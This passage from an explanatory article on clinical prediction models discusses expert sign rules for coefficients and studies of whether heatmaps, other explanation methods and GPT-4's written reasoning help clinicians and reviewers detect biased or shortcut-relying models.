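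They also tested stepwise selection, which removes the predictors with the weakest statistical evidence, and shrinkage, which pulls coefficients towards zero. Strict stepwise selection did relatively poorly on independent data, while models with a limited number of important predictors and shrunken coefficients did substantially better. Outside knowledge made the models more stable and more accurate, but that knowledge included published estimates of the coefficients as well as their expected signs. The signs alone probably helped only slightly.

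The sign rule should help when sampling error gives a coefficient the wrong sign. Suppose a predictor's true coefficient, *β*, is positive, and estimates from different samples follow a bell curve around *β* with standard error *s*. The chance that an estimate is negative is Φ(−*β*/*s*), the proportion of a standard bell curve below −*β*/*s*. When *β* equals *s*, this is 16%. If the expert has the sign right, the rule can only improve the coefficient, because replacing a negative estimate with zero always brings it closer to *β*.

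The table gives the coefficient's average squared error with the rule divided by its average squared error without the rule. Each row represents four times as many patients as the row above, which halves the standard error. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out how dropping one predictor changes the coefficients of the others.

| Size of the true coefficient, in standard errors | Expert right about the sign | Expert wrong about the sign |
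|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 4.04 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 16.0 |

In the smallest sample, the rule helps even if the expert is wrong, because an estimate that noisy is worse than assuming no effect. Shrinkage helps for the same reason and doesn't require an expert. In the largest sample, the rule makes almost no difference if the expert is right and does a lot of harm if the expert is wrong.

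An unexpected sign is also stronger evidence against the expert in a large sample than in a small one. Suppose that experts are right about the sign 90% of the time, and that in a small sample the true coefficient is one standard error above or below zero. If the expert expects a positive coefficient and the estimate is one standard error below zero, the expert has a 55% chance of being right. With four times as many patients, the same estimate is two standard errors below zero, and the chance falls to 0.3%. The developer should then check for a coding error or a real association in the unexpected direction. The sign rule would have removed asthma from the pneumonia model, although the low death rate of patients with asthma was probably a real association, since it appeared in such a large dataset.

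The rule also depends on who supplies the expected signs. *Prognosis and prognostic research* gives a formula for the risk of nausea or vomiting in the 24 hours after surgery:

score = −2.28 + 1.27 (female) + 0.65 (previous nausea after surgery, or motion sickness) + 0.72 (non-smoker) + 0.78 (opioids after surgery)

The score is the log-odds of nausea or vomiting. For a woman who receives opioids and has no such history, the formula gives a risk of 62% if she doesn't smoke and 44% if she does. Someone who assumed smoking always makes patients worse would drop smoking from the formula, although it has nearly as much weight as opioid use.

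### Clinicians who saw a biased model's explanation

A hospital can ask clinicians to watch for implausible reasoning while they use a model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this works. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

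The clinicians first assessed two patients without help, with 73.0% accuracy. They then saw model predictions for six more patients, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would also see explanations in the form of heatmaps, like the saliency maps of the COVID-19 networks.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density instead of signs of infection. In a case from e-HAIL's version of the article, the patient did not have pneumonia and the heatmap clearly marked irrelevant features outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

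The table gives the clinicians' accuracy, with the change from their baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only (231 clinicians) | Prediction and heatmap (226 clinicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the difference was not significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps may have prevented more than half of the loss of accuracy or none of it. Even with heatmaps, clinicians were clearly less accurate than they were without a model.

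These figures also imply a limit on how common biased predictions can be before clinicians do better without AI. If a fraction *q* of predictions is biased, AI without explanations improves average accuracy when 2.9(1 − *q*) > 11.3*q*, which requires *q* to be below about 20%. With explanations, the limit is about 33%. Both limits are rough because the underlying estimates are uncertain and clinicians may behave differently with real patients. But they suggest that a hospital gains more from keeping biased models rare than from expecting staff to catch them.

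The clinicians may have failed because they didn't look closely at the heatmaps or didn't understand them. A clinician could also have seen that the model was relying on bone and still thought that an 80-year-old with respiratory failure might well have pneumonia. An odd explanation is a reason to give the prediction less weight, but it doesn't reveal the correct diagnosis. Sarah Jabbour, quoted by Malcom and Smith, says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

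### Shortcuts that the reviewer does not suspect

Developers have more time than clinicians to study explanations and can look at many cases. In a 2016 demonstration, researchers used the LIME method to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow in the background. But people looking for such a shortcut often already know what it is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also help people find shortcuts they don't already know about.

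The experiments used networks trained to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays or identify dog breeds. All the training images of a single class carried one added signal: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Reliance on the signal was tested by adding it to images that the network had placed in other classes and counting how often the network switched to the class linked to that signal. A network was called "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

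They then tested three kinds of explanation:

- feature attributions, again in the form of heatmaps
- concept activation, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined
- rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

When the researchers knew what to look for, they could detect the tag and the stripes using attributions and concept activation, but these methods were less effective for the blur. To imitate a reviewer who didn't know about the signal, they compared explanations of spurious and normal networks on images without it. If the explanations look alike, the reviewer has no reason to suspect the spurious network. None of the three kinds of explanation could conclusively reveal the unknown signal.

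A reviewer may easily miss the images that contain a telltale signal. Suppose that 2% of a hospital's X-rays carry a tag. A reviewer who inspects attributions for 50 random images has a 36% chance of seeing no tagged image, and might overlook the tag even if one or two tagged images appear. Adebayo and colleagues advise people who want to confirm a suspicion to choose images that contain the suspected signal and to compute the attribution for the class linked to it. This advice is of little use to someone who doesn't yet suspect a particular signal.

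The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned a random group of participants about possible spurious signals and did not warn the rest. No type of explanation helped unwarned participants detect that a model relied on a spurious signal. Among those who were warned, only concept activation helped, and only when the signal was visible. Most participants were presumably not experts on dogs, but people don't need expertise to see that a tag or stripes are not part of a dog.

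*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some types of explanation may be effective. It proposes a way to compare all types on the same task, again for signals unknown to the user. An explanation can help in practice only if it differs between sound and flawed models and a person notices the difference.

One partial solution is to give reviewers a list of suspect features to check. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, published in 2025, advises examining how much a model relies on features such as age, race, sex and length of stay across all patients. It treats disproportionately high importance as a possible sign of bias, to be investigated by comparing results between groups. This could have exposed the model that predicted pneumonia in everyone over 80, if its developers could have measured its use of age. It would not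 help with a signal missing from the list, such as the difference between two manufacturers' X-ray machines.

Explanations can also make a sound model look flawed. Adebayo and colleagues found that attributions sometimes suggested that a network relied on a signal when it did not. A reviewer who trusted those attributions would reject a sound model. Neither this experiment nor the one with hospital clinicians measured how often people reject an accurate model because it really does use something odd. Researchers could measure this by showing experts some models that use shortcuts and others that use strange but reliable features, such as the networks that recognise a patient's sex from the retina, and counting how many of each the experts reject. Both counts matter because an expert who rejected every strange model would catch all the strange-looking shortcuts but would also reject every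 model with strange but reliable features.

### Explanations in words

Language models can give their reasons in sentences, which clinicians may find easier to check than a heatmap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, already an old model when the study appeared, and did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

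| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone, in points | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 (not significant) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

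Step-by-step reasoning helped most, with a significant advantage of 7.2 points over a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. The last column does not support this very well, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with step-by-step reasoning and with hardly any explanation. Some of the gain may instead have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct. It was not significant when they looked only at cases in which the three outputs were all right or all wrong, but this excluded cases where the advice may have mattered most.

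The radiologists did not seem to treat a wrong explanation as a warning. Those who saw five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first diagnosis 63.3% of the time when the explanation was correct and 80.0% of the time when it was also wrong. Among those who saw a single diagnosis, the figures were 25.0% and 30.6%. These percentages come from different patients, and some cases may have misled GPT-4 and the radiologists in the same way. Still, radiologists who used the explanation to screen the diagnosis should have followed it less often when the explanation was wrong.

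GPT-4's errors in this study were ordinary, and the researchers did not train it to use a shortcut, so the results cannot be compared directly with those for the biased pneumonia model. A written explanation can help a radiologist think about the patient without showing which features produced the diagnosis. Like the descriptions of missing X-rays, it can also make medical sense and still be false.
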